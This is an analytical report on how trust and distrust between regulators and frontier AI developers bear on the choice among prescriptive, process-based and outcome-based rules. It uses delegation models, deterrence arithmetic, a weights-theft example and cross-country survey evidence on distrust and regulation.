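# Trust between regulators and AI developers, and the choice between prescriptive, process-based and outcome-based rules

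## Kinds of rules and kinds of trust

Governments regulate hazardous industries with several kinds of rules. Prescriptive rules can specify the equipment a firm must install. Process-based rules can require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Outcome-based rules can set a required result, or a payment for harm, and leave the method to the firm. Governments face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trust matters here because a rule that leaves decisions to a developer relies on the developer to decide well. A legislature that distrusts AI companies might therefore prefer to tell them exactly what to do.

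The companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, know more about them than anyone else. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 American study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, defines regulators as bodies that issue binding commands to firms, monitor compliance and impose the consequences of a breach. This definition covers legislatures and courts as well as agencies, but excludes voluntary commitments. A developer's own safety framework (a document saying which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level) therefore becomes regulation only when a law makes it binding. Auditors are outside bodies that check a firm against a stated standard. The public bears much of the harm when controls fail, and mostly cannot judge the controls for itself. GOBAREG's *Conceptual notes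 & theoretical framework*, the working theory of a Flemish research project on regulation, argues that regulators exist because citizens who cannot assess a firm need to rely on an agency that can.

### The two-by-two of rule designs

The usual labels for rules are vague, and some imply a judgement, with "prescriptive" tending to sound bad and "performance-based" good. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, instead sorts rules by two distinctions. According to The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, the names for these distinctions come from the National Academies study, which drew on his earlier work.

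One distinction is between means rules, which require an action, and ends rules, which require a result. The other is between micro rules, which address one contributor to a problem, and macro rules, which address the problem itself. The American road safety agency has issued both micro and macro rules. Its hundreds of vehicle standards deal separately with lights, brakes, stability and occupant protection, each of which affects the number of road deaths. For fuel economy, the agency sets an average that a carmaker's whole fleet must reach, and the carmaker can reach it through lighter bodies, smaller engines or a different mix of models.

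Crossing the two distinctions gives four designs. The examples are the National Academies' own.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval | Outcome-based rule, as a performance standard: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| **Macro** | Process-based rule: analyse threats and risks; run a safety management programme and revise it at regular intervals | Outcome-based rule, as a general duty or liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

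Prescriptive and process-based rules share a column, which causes some confusion, because a process-based rule also prescribes. It requires managers to analyse, plan, act and check, and doesn't let them substitute another way of running the firm, but it leaves the choice of technical controls to them. Usage in the literature is loose enough that the National Academies place the label "performance-based regulation" in two different cells. They count the safety case, a firm's written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as a process-based design.

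Where a disclosure duty belongs in the table depends on its purpose. A requirement to publish test results is a micro-means rule if it is meant to help customers choose between products, but a macro-means rule if it is meant to make the firm notice its own contribution to a danger and deal with it. The same applies to AI laws that rely on published safety documents.

The committee was thinking of industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. Its categories logically apply to AI too, but the micro row is harder to use when nobody knows how a harm comes about. Security engineers understand fairly well how a thief might copy a model, but it is much less clear how a model might come to mislead the people testing it, so a regulator would struggle to specify a measure that would prevent it.

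### One duty written four ways

Take the duty to prevent the theft of model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them, and has the computers to run them, can use the model without its developer's supervision. Limits on access to weights already figure among the risk measures that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes. A government that wanted to make protection compulsory could choose any of these (the wording is illustrative):

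1. *Prescriptive.* Store the weights only on machines with no route to the public internet, require two named employees to approve every copy, and keep the access logs for two years.
2. *Outcome-based, as a performance standard.* Once a year, give a testing team thirty days to try to steal the weights. The attempt must fail.
3. *Process-based.* Analyse who might steal the weights and by what route, write a plan to stop them, carry it out, and review it every six months and after every incident.
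4. *Outcome-based, as liability.* If anyone steals the weights, pay for the harm that results.

An inspector can check much of the prescriptive version quickly. The National Academies consider this the main advantage of such rules, and their weakness that the list of required measures doesn't change when better ones appear. The firm can also comply with the rule and still lose the weights if the two named employees take a bribe.

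The test attack comes closer to measuring what the public cares about, but a pass means only that one team's attack failed within thirty days. A foreign intelligence service may have years.

Under process-based rules, the developer's own engineers analyse the risks, which is sensible if they know the system best. The regulator then needs staff who can tell a serious analysis from a filled-in template, and the National Academies warn that agencies may lack them. A firm that merely fills in a template is box-ticking, meaning that it meets the wording of the duty without reducing the risk.

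Liability can work without an inspector before the theft, but only if the firm expects to be held to account and can pay. The committee notes that firms may assume no accident will happen, or count on bankruptcy and insurance to limit their losses. Where the harm could be catastrophic, penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control.

A government that writes prescriptive rules out of distrust still has to trust its own officials to know what stops a thief. A process-based rule relies on the developer's judgement and honesty, a performance standard on the quality of the test, and liability on the courts and the firm's ability to pay damages. A legislature can enact all four together, and most regulatory regimes are mixtures.

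The labels on the last two versions depend on treating theft as the problem. If the problem is instead what thieves later do with the model, theft is one of several pathways to it, and every rule on the list is micro.

### Detail and strictness

People often say "prescriptive" when they mean detailed, or strict. Neither follows from the kind of rule.

A process-based rule can run to hundreds of pages and still let the developer choose its own security measures. It might specify the headings of the theft-risk analysis, the qualifications of whoever signs it, the attackers it must consider and the dates of review. A prescriptive rule can be vague, such as "use suitable access controls", or precise but ineffective. Requiring staff to change their passwords once a year is precise but would prevent very few thefts.

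Strictness has two meanings in this literature. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Coglianese calls a rule lax when it demands little. GOBAREG uses "stringency" to mean the severity of the sanction. A rule can demand a great deal and carry a trivial fine, so it helps to say which is meant.

GOBAREG, the Flemish project, scores rules separately on discretion, clarity and stringency, and its hypotheses show why the distinction matters. It expects innovation to do best when the goal is clear, firms have wide discretion over means, and sanctions are moderate to low. It expects medium discretion, high clarity and heavy sanctions to work better for hitting a specific policy target. These are predictions, not findings. A third prediction has some support from earlier research by Wim Timmer. When a law sets only a goal, agencies, intermediaries and courts tend to issue guidance to make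 it more certain, and GOBAREG expects discretion to shrink as that guidance accumulates. If that is right, a flexible statute can become a detailed regime without legislators voting for one.

Counting pages of law, permits or procedures can mislead researchers who study distrust, because it measures how much regulation a country has but doesn't show whether the rules are prescriptive.

### Competence, intentions and candour

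*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The last condition separates trust from cooperation. If a firm behaves well because inspectors are standing in its data centre, it is cooperating, and the regulator has not had to trust it. Checking a firm's claims against evidence the firm does not control, known as verification, reduces how much trust a regulator needs.

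Mayer and colleagues reviewed the traits that earlier writers had given as grounds for trust and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. For relations between regulators and companies, the nearest equivalents are competence, intentions and candour. Competence means the same as ability. Benevolence means wishing the truster well apart from any profit motive, which no regulator should expect of a company. It is more useful to ask whether the firm's intentions, including making a profit, point towards safety. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts, while candour is the narrower trait of reporting what the firm knows even when the report will hurt it.

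A regulator can trust a developer in some respects and not in others. Suppose a developer has an excellent security team and strong commercial reasons to keep its weights out of a rival's hands. A regulator could reasonably trust its competence and, on this matter, most of its intentions, but the developer also has strong reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. Trust also varies by subject, as Mayer and colleagues stress, so a firm that deserves trust on network security may not deserve it on judging whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

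Their model describes one person trusting another inside an organisation. It fits companies and agencies less well, because a company has no single character. Its engineers may be frank while its lawyers are not, and a new chief executive can change how both groups behave.

Low trust may also differ in kind from distrust. *Trust and distrust in public governance settings* (2024) suggests treating trust and distrust as distinct concepts, each with its own causes and effects. A regulator may have little trust in a new AI company simply because it has no record to go on, while a regulator that has caught a company hiding a test result has reason to distrust it. The two regulators might write different rules.

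### Who has to trust whom

The basic relationships are between citizens, firms and regulators. According to a *Book review* (2017), Six and Verhoest's collection *Trust in regulatory regimes* starts from the assumption that citizens' trust in a provider depends on their trust in its regulator. Most citizens never meet an AI regulator, so they must rely on indirect information, while officials and company staff who deal with each other every month can build trust from experience. These two kinds of trust may conflict, because close working relations that help a regulator judge a developer can look like collusion to outsiders.

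Auditors are another party that the regulator, the public and the developer must trust. The regulator and the public rely on the auditor's report, often without seeing the evidence behind it, and the developer must give the auditor access to its systems even though the auditor could leak what it finds.

The developer's trust in the regulator gets less attention, though process-based rules depend heavily on it. An honest theft-risk analysis lists the developer's weak points. Before handing it over, the developer has to believe that the agency can keep it secret (competence), that officials want it for safety rather than for a political quarrel (intentions), and that they have been truthful about how they will use it (candour). Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict how such a boss will react, but they don't bring him bad news.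 Similarly, if a regulator fines firms for every weakness they report, they will soon stop reporting weaknesses.

### Four responses to distrust

A regulator that has lost confidence in a developer can specify more, verify more, punish more or delegate less. In the case of the weights:

- To specify more, it adds named security measures, or adds detail to the analysis it already requires.
- To verify more, it sends inspectors, demands the access logs or brings in an auditor.
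- To punish more, it raises the fine or the damages for a theft.
- To delegate less, it takes a decision away from the developer. It might insist on approving the security plan before training starts, or run the test attack with its own staff.

Of the four, only specifying more can lead to prescriptive rules, and it does not always do so, because the extra detail may go into a process-based duty. The other three can be combined with a rule of any design. The National Academies likewise treat permits, inspections and penalties as ways of enforcing a rule, separate from its design.

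How a regulator should respond to distrust depends on what it doubts. If it doubts the developer's competence and knows better itself, it can reasonably prescribe specific measures. If it doubts the developer's intentions, it should use penalties to change the developer's incentives. More detailed rules help least when the regulator doubts the developer's candour, because a firm willing to lie about its risk analysis can also lie about its access logs unless somebody checks them. Prescriptive rules may make that checking easier, but it is still necessary.

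All four responses to distrust have drawbacks. In *A Question of Trust*, her Reith lectures for the BBC, O'Neill (2002) asked whether elaborate systems of accountability and control damage the trust they are supposed to restore. Mayer and colleagues cite work that describes legalistic remedies as weak and impersonal substitutes for trust. Both points are reasons to expect that a response to distrust can deepen it, but neither shows that checking is a mistake when the stakes are high and the firm's record is poor.

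### Three questions for the evidence

*Does low trust raise demand for prescriptive rules?* The dominant view in the literature, according to *Regulation, Trust and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Calveras, Ganuza and Gómez, 2026), is that less trusting societies have more regulation. This is a correlation, and the influence could run either way. It also concerns the amount of regulation, not whether the rules are prescriptive. A society might respond to distrust with more audits and heavier fines, which could raise its measured level of regulation without adding any prescriptive rules.

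GOBAREG treats trust as both a result of successful goal-based rules and a condition for their success. If both are true, regimes that start with some trust could build on it, while those that start without it could remain without it. Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest (2026), in *Regulation and Trust*, distinguish five possible relationships between trust and regulation: decoupled, substitutive, undermining, complementary and reinforcing. They find that the two often complement or even reinforce each other, and that the relationship can shift over time. Calveras and colleagues also argue that trust and the enforcement of rules can be complements under plausible conditions. On that view, a government with too little trust cannot simply make up for it with more enforcement.

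*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for process-based regulation of AI, and existing AI laws already combine prescriptive, process-based and outcome-based rules. But the public is most likely to demand new rules on frontier AI just after a developer has broken its trust. If process-based rules work only where trust already exists, that is the worst time to introduce them, unless verification can replace trust.

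## Formal models of distrust and discretion

Economists study the trade-off between control and expertise with a delegation model, in which a principal has the authority to make a decision but an agent has the information to make it well and wants a somewhat different result. In this report, the principal is a regulator and the agent is an AI developer. Economists often trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it further in 1991. Political scientists, notably David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran and later John Huber and Charles Shipan, used similar reasoning to ask how much a legislature should leave to a government agency.

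### The model in numbers

Let s be the right level of precaution for a new AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1. All values of s are equally likely, and only the developer learns s. The regulator wants the developer to take precaution s, while the developer wants s + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the level the developer takes and the level that side wants, so a gap of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a gap of 0.1. The regulator can't pay or fine the developer. It can only decide in advance which levels to allow.

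In this model, the regulator's distrust concerns the developer's intentions. The larger b is, the more reason the regulator has to expect the developer to misuse its freedom.

The simplest option is a fixed rule. The best fixed level is 1/2, which gives the regulator an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, however biased the developer is. Under full discretion, the developer always chooses s + b, so the level is off by b and the regulator loses b².

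The regulator can also allow discretion up to a cap, c. The developer then chooses its preferred level if that is below c, and c otherwise. The best cap equals the average right level across the cases in which it binds. Those cases run from s = c − b to s = 1, so their average is (c − b + 1)/2, which equals c when c = 1 − b. The cap doesn't bind in a share 1 − 2b of cases, and the loss in each is b². In the remaining cases the error is uniformly distributed between −b and b, which adds (2/3)b³ to the expected loss. The total expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2.

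| Bias b | Loss: fixed rule at 1/2 | Loss: full discretion | Loss: discretion capped at 1 − b | Cases in which the developer gets its way under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | none |

Full discretion becomes worse than the fixed rule once b exceeds about 0.29. Capped discretion does better than both until b reaches 1/2. At that point the cap is also 1/2 and the developer always chooses it, so capped discretion is equivalent to the fixed rule.

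This is the formal case for answering distrust with fixed rules, since the best amount of discretion shrinks to nothing as b grows. But it shrinks gradually, and a regulator that expects the developer to be wrong by 0.3, nearly a third of the scale, should still let the developer choose freely in 40% of cases.

### When the developer wants too little precaution

So far, the developer has wanted more precaution than the regulator. This is only a convention, which comes from applications such as managers who want to overspend. For AI, the usual fear is that the developer wants less precaution, so let it want s − b. The regulator then sets a floor at b instead of a cap at 1 − b, and all the losses in the table stay the same. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) derives a rule of this form, a minimum acceptable option, for a different kind of negotiation.

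When b = 0.3, the floor is also 0.3, and it changes the developer's choice only if the right level of precaution is below 0.6. If the right level is 0.9, the developer chooses 0.6 with or without the floor. A minimum standard therefore improves precaution for moderately risky models, requires too much for the safest ones, and leaves the shortfall for the most dangerous ones unchanged.

Part of the reason is that squared losses penalize too much precaution and too little equally. If a shortfall is instead four times as bad as an excess of the same size, the best floor rises from b to 2b, and discretion disappears once b reaches 1/3, leaving a fixed rule at 2/3. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for fixed rules at any given level of distrust. People who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI have a reason to favor prescriptive rules even if they distrust its developers no more than other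 people do.

### What the developer knows

If s ranges over a width R instead of 1, the loss under the fixed rule is R²/12, because the regulator's single guess can be further from s when the range is wider. The loss under full discretion is still b², so full discretion is better whenever b is less than about 0.29 times R. With b at 0.3 and R at 2, the loss is 0.33 under the fixed rule and 0.09 under full discretion. With R at 0.5, the fixed rule is better because its loss is only 0.02, while the loss under full discretion is still 0.09.

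So a regulator that knows little about the right precautions should tolerate more bias, and can tighten its rules as it learns. Similarly, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting frontier AI regulation with broad principles and adding specific rules later.

The argument depends on the developer knowing what the regulator doesn't. To model distrust of competence, suppose the developer sees only a noisy reading of s and acts on it as if it were accurate. Full discretion then loses b² plus the variance of the noise. With b at 0.1 and a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is more than the fixed rule loses, even though the developer's intentions are nearly perfect.

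A developer that knew its readings were poor would lean towards the middle of the scale and lose less, so part of the loss comes from overconfidence. Uncertainty that the developer cannot resolve also adds to the loss. In *Random Cap*, a study of delegation when the principal knows only the average value of s, Jia (2026) notes that such uncertainty adds a variance term to the problem. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, the regulator has no reason to give it discretion.

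Process-based rules make most sense as a way to reduce this noise. If a compulsory risk analysis cuts the developer's typical error from 0.3 to 0.15, the loss under full discretion falls from 0.10 to about 0.03, well below the loss under the fixed rule. But the analysis doesn't reduce b, because a firm that understands a danger perfectly may still prefer to spend less on preventing it.

### Menus, budgets and approvals

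A cap or a floor is the best design only for certain patterns of risk. Jia gives a counterexample in which the right level is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal odds, and the agent (here, the developer) wants 0.1 more than the right level. If the regulator permits only those two levels, the developer picks the right one every time, because the wrong one is much further from what it wants. The loss is zero, compared with 0.005 under the best cap. The same menu works if the developer wants 0.1 too little. Where AI risks fall into a few distinct classes, a regulator could therefore prescribe a package of measures for each class and let even a biased developer choose the package. In Jia's example, the developer would choose wrongly only if its bias exceeded 0.25, half the distance between the two levels.

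*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when the regulator can't say how likely the different values of s are. If the regulator has to announce a single set of permitted levels, it should grant full discretion when b is at most 1/2 and fix the level at 1/2 when b is larger. Caps offer no improvement. At b = 0.3, full discretion never loses more than 0.09, whereas the fixed rule loses 0.25 if the right level is 0 or 1. When all values were equally likely, full discretion was slightly worse than the fixed rule at this bias, so not knowing the odds makes discretion more attractive.

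Randomising the rule can reduce the worst-case loss further. In an example with b at 1/2, He et al. fix the level at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the developer choose any level from 1/2 to 1, which cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. Their best rule has a default level that is always allowed, a forbidden band just beyond it, and sometimes a further range of permitted levels with random limits. It remains the best rule when the regulator knows only the largest bias the developer might have, which is roughly the case when a regulator deals with a company it has no record of.

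Jia acknowledges that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. The forbidden band is more practical. If it were adapted to a developer that wants too little precaution, the developer could follow a strict default or switch to a much lighter regime, but could not choose anything in between. It would switch only when the right level of precaution was low enough to make such a large reduction attractive.

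Safety regulation also covers several decisions at once. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that is heavily and equally biased on two decisions. Separate limits on each decision would leave the agent no discretion. A single limit on the total leaves it some, and is optimal because the agent and the principal disagree about the total but not about the difference between the two decisions. A regulator that expects a developer to underspend on safety could set a minimum for total safety spending and let the developer divide it between testing and security. This would work less well if the developer particularly wanted to skimp on one of them.

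A regulator can also have the developer propose a level and then approve or refuse it, as a licensing agency does. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), Wouter Dessein found in 2002 that full delegation beats this arrangement unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Dessein took the consequence of a refusal as given, but Tymofiy Mylovanov later showed that approval does as well as the best delegation rule if the principal chooses that consequence well. A licensing regime for frontier AI would therefore have to decide what happens to a model after a refusal, such as a ban, a delay or release with restrictions.

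### Detection and fines

All of this assumes the regulator cannot punish the developer. Suppose instead that a developer gains 10 by cheating on a safety duty and pays a fine of 50 if the regulator catches it. The expected fine is 50 times the probability of detection, so a firm that cares only about money stops cheating once that probability reaches 20%. In general, a fine deters cheating only if the fine times the probability of detection is at least as large as the gain.

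If the developer gained 100 from a violation, a fine of 50 would not deter it even if the regulator caught every violation. This could happen if a few months' lead over competitors is worth more than any fine a court would impose.

How easily an inspector can detect cheating depends on what the rule requires. An inspector might notice a missing access log in 80% of cases but recognise a hollow risk analysis in only 10% (the numbers are invented). A fine of 50 would then deter the first kind of cheating but not the second. This gives a distrustful regulator a reason to prescribe specific measures, regardless of which measures work best. The regulator could instead double the fine or find auditors who can spot 20% of hollow analyses.

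In the delegation model, fines could also replace limits on the developer's discretion. The developer gains b² by choosing its preferred level of precaution over the right level, s. If an auditor could establish s afterwards, an expected fine above b² would make the developer choose s. At b = 0.3 and a detection rate of 20%, a fine of just over 0.45 on the model's scale would be enough. But the auditor would have to judge how much precaution was right, which takes nearly as much expertise as making the decision.

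### When to settle the content of a rule

A regulator can decide what it requires before the developer acts, or it can impose a broad duty and decide later what the duty demanded. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls the first a rule and the second a standard, which is different from a performance standard. Rules usually take more work to create because someone has to settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to use because each firm has to predict what the duty will require and each court or agency has to apply it afresh.

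Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall at the twenty-third use. Traffic laws are applied that many times within minutes, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and the technology may change enough to make a rule obsolete before anyone has applied it 23 times.

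Kaplow, by contrast, argues that firms are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply, before acting, what it requires. This matters a great deal when the harm is irreversible. If a court decides only after a model's weights are stolen that the developer should have kept them offline, the ruling comes too late to protect that model.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats a law's precision and timing as separate features, so rules set early need not be detailed. A legislature can set a crude requirement in advance, and a court can apply a very detailed one afterwards.

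Kaplow's comparison is about costs, and distrust plays little part in it. Distrust matters more once firms have something to hide. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator setting capital requirements for banks. The regulator wants a high requirement if compliance costs are low and a low requirement if they are high, but only the banks know their costs. Under a standard, the banks choose their capital first and the regulator learns from their choices. This is most useful when the regulator is very uncertain about costs, and it works well with many small banks because no single bank can influence the final requirement.

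A single large bank can exploit the arrangement. If adding capital later is expensive, the bank starts with too little, knowing that the regulator won't think it worthwhile to force a change. A rule set in advance prevents this. Frontier AI looks more like the single large bank. A developer could train a model without a costly safeguard and then argue, truthfully, that adding it now would mean starting again. Distrust of a few powerful firms is therefore a good reason to set duties early, though these could just as easily require a result or a completed analysis as a specific safeguard.

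### Firms that distrust the regulator

Firms can also distrust regulators. A telephone company that has laid its cables can't take them elsewhere if the government then forces down its prices, so a company that fears this wants the terms fixed before it invests. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, studied this danger, which they call administrative expropriation or manipulation, in the telecommunications industries of Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom.

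Fixed rules are one of several protections against arbitrary action by officials. According to *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, performance can be satisfactory under a wide range of procedures as long as something restrains such action. The World Bank's summary of the five country studies, *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to changed circumstances, and adds that some countries can safely give regulators substantial discretion. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, report that investment in British telecommunications jumped although the country had little experience of regulating private utilities and no constitutional protection against regulatory discretion. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional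 Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that European governments set up independent regulatory agencies partly to make promises to investors more credible.

AI developers also make large investments that they can't recover, especially in data centres, although they can move a trained model abroad far more easily than a telephone company can move its cables. A developer might ask for precise rules because it fears that officials will hold up a finished model for political reasons, but a legislature might write the same rules because it distrusts the developer. Researchers can't tell from the text of a detailed statute alone which of the two wanted the detail.

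But the legislature wants to restrict the developer's discretion, while the developer wants to restrict the regulator's, so a clear performance standard would satisfy the developer just as well as a list of required measures.

### Firms that exploit detailed rules

The delegation model assumes perfect obedience, so a fixed rule at 1/2 produces precaution of 1/2. A real firm can follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and then defend the result as legal. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance. The usual example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using elaborate corporate structures to keep debts out of its accounts.

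A rule might require two named employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. A developer could avoid this requirement by giving a business partner unlimited remote access to the original, so that nobody makes a copy. It could also train a second model to imitate the first and hand that over, since its weights are different numbers. The regulator could amend the rule to cover both cases, but the developer's lawyers would then look for gaps in the amendment.

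In the model, if a firm complies with the rule at 1/2 but delivers real precaution of only 1/2 − g, the regulator's average loss rises from 1/12 to 1/12 + g². If the firm can cut as much precaution under the rule as it would under full discretion, so that g equals b, the fixed rule is worse than full discretion at every level of bias. A regulator that could predict the gap would set the rule higher, but creative compliance works by being hard to predict.

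This reverses the usual inference for one kind of untrustworthy firm. Detailed rules control a careless or mildly biased developer reasonably well, but they give a determined, well-advised one a list of what it has to get around. A broader duty is harder to evade on a technicality, provided someone is willing and able to enforce its purpose.

The evidence from accounting is less clear than people sometimes suggest. British regulators and accountants credited their principles-based approach with preventing a scandal like Enron in the UK. *Evading Enron* compares British and American accounting rules to see whether the British ones were distinctively principles-based. If they were not, the difference in the two countries' outcomes is not evidence about principles-based rules.

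### Regulators who may not enforce

Most of these models assume that the regulator does its job. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, drop that assumption in a game among users, AI creators and regulators. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a creator whether to pay the extra cost of following the rules, and a regulator whether to pay the cost of enforcing them. The game is evolutionary, meaning players tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better, so the model doesn't require them to be fully rational or well informed.

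A creator gains by complying only if u × x × z exceeds the cost of compliance, where u is the punishment, x the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. This is the earlier deterrence condition with x × z replacing the probability of detection. In the paper's numerical examples, compliance costs 0.5 and the punishment is 1.5, so more than a third of regulators must enforce for creators to gain by complying, even if every user adopts.

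In the basic version of the model, regulators stop enforcing the rules, because they receive funding whenever users adopt AI and enforcement only adds to their costs. Harsher punishments change nothing, because nobody imposes them. Creators cut corners on safety, and users adopt AI only if even unsafe AI is worth having.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first rewards regulators for catching unsafe creators. In some simulations this produces an endless cycle in which creators comply because regulators enforce, regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody to catch, and creators go back to cutting corners. In the second, users check the regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt the AI if it is bad, so regulators that don't enforce lose their funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, this can lead to full trust, real enforcement and safe development. When enforcement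 costs 5, more than the funding it protects, this conditional trust is not enough.

Distrust helps in this game because users withhold trust from bad regulators but not from good ones, while the rules stay the same. This supports the idea that verification can partly replace trust, but the mechanism has limits that matter for frontier AI. People who refuse to use a model can still be harmed by criminals who use it. Legislatures also usually fund public agencies from taxes, so a drop in AI use would not cut an agency's budget as it does in the game. The mechanism fits private auditors better, if their clients' customers can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

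### The assumptions behind prescriptive rules

In the delegation model, distrust leads to fixed rules when the regulator doubts the developer's intentions, knows roughly how much precaution is right, and can neither fine the developer nor check its judgement. The fixed rule must also work as intended. The case for fixed rules is stronger if too little precaution is much worse than too much.

The argument that distrust favours fixed rules weakens or reverses if the developer knows far more than the regulator, if an auditor can tell good judgement from bad, or if the firm is skilled at following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Doubts about the developer's competence favour a fixed rule only if the regulator knows better than the developer what should be done. Otherwise the regulator may do more good by making the developer study the problem.

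Justifying a prescriptive rule takes more than justifying a fixed one, because the model includes a level of precaution but no particular measures, such as a valve, log or password. A regulator could fix that level with a performance standard, such as a test attack that must fail. To justify a prescriptive rule, the regulator must also be better at recognising the right actions than at measuring the result. This may be true of some security measures, but it is much less likely for dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

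Frontier AI has a few powerful developers under commercial pressure and could cause very large harms, which favours firm rules set early. But its regulators are unsure what to require, which favours discretion. Nobody has measured b or R for an AI company, so there is no way to tell from the models which consideration is larger.

These models also assume a regulator who chooses rules by calculating their likely effects. But voters and legislators may demand rules simply because they don't trust companies. In the model of Philippe Aghion and colleagues, for example, distrust among citizens raises the demand for regulation.

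## Surveys and laboratory experiments on distrust

Survey data give some support to the idea that distrust itself creates demand for regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) compared up to 57 countries and found that governments tend to regulate business more heavily where people trust each other less.

Their main measure of distrust comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them. For each country, they averaged the share of respondents who gave the cautious answer over surveys between 1981 and 2003, then compared that average with several measures of regulation.

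| Area | What the measure covers | R² with distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Steps an entrepreneur must complete to open a business legally | 0.32 |
| Prices | How freely firms can set their own prices | 0.34 |
| Employment | Restrictions on hiring, working hours and firing | 0.11 |
| Courts | How closely legislation controls a simple civil case | 0.15 |

R² is the share of the differences between countries that distrust statistically accounts for, so 0.32 means about a third. The price and court figures appear in a 2008 draft by Aghion and colleagues. The draft also reports an R² of 0.65 for state control of minimum wages, but only across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

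Aghion and colleagues also controlled for income, education and population, because richer and better-educated countries could be both more trusting and less regulated. Distrust was still linked to more entry rules. They estimate that a country where 70% of people are distrustful has about 54% more steps to opening a business than a similar country where 40% are, or roughly 12 steps instead of 8.

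The link between distrust and heavier regulation doesn't hold among poor countries, where some former communist states combined high distrust with light regulation. Finland, Norway and Sweden are also exceptions, because their employment rules are rigid even though their citizens are trusting.

These findings don't show that distrustful countries prefer prescriptive rules. The entry measure counts something like prescriptive rules, since each step to opening a business is a specific action, but it leaves out process-based and outcome-based rules, and distrustful countries may have more of all three. The court measure is closer to measuring discretion, because it rises as legislation dictates more of what happens in a case such as evicting a tenant who hasn't paid rent. But its link with distrust is fairly weak, and it concerns the discretion of courts, not firms.

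These figures also measure how much ordinary citizens trust people in general. A regulator deciding how to oversee a particular company may have a quite different level of trust in that company.

### Why people want rules from corrupt officials

Aghion and colleagues explain the correlation with a model in which families raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Entrepreneurs produce varying amounts of output, and uncivic ones also harm everyone else, for example through pollution or shoddy goods. Citizens vote on whether to let anyone start a business or to have officials control entry.

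Officials can't tell which entrepreneurs are civic, so civic officials turn every applicant away to be safe. Uncivic officials let in anyone who pays a bribe, and they earn the most by charging half a unit. Civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay, so under regulation the only people in business are uncivic entrepreneurs who met an uncivic official and were productive enough to afford the bribe.

If α is the share of people who are civic and e is the harm, society's average output, net of the harm, is about 1/2 − (1 − α)e with free entry and (1 − α)²(3/4 − e)/2 with regulation. When e is 1.5 and everyone is civic, free entry yields 0.5 and regulation yields 0. If nobody is civic, the yields are −1 with free entry and −0.375 with regulation. At this level of harm, voters do better with regulation when fewer than about 63% of people are civic.

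This explains the puzzling survey finding that people in countries with bad governments often want more government. In the society with no civic people, every official takes bribes, but the bribes still keep half of the harmful businesses out. Voters there would want even tighter control, because a complete ban would yield 0.

Regulation then affects how families raise their children. Civic people do slightly better where entry is free, because the model gives them a small productivity advantage, but uncivic people do better where officials control entry, because they are willing to pay and collect bribes. A society can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one with civic people and no regulation, the other with uncivic people and heavy regulation.

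Voters in this model choose only between free entry and a ban that corrupt officials will waive, so the model can't show whether distrust favours one kind of rule over another. Distrust alone doesn't produce the ban, though, because the harm also has to be large. Aghion and colleagues assume that the harm from an uncivic business exceeds anything the business could produce. If the harm were smaller, they note in a footnote, society would prefer an entry fee equal to the harm over an outright ban, however civic or uncivic its people were.

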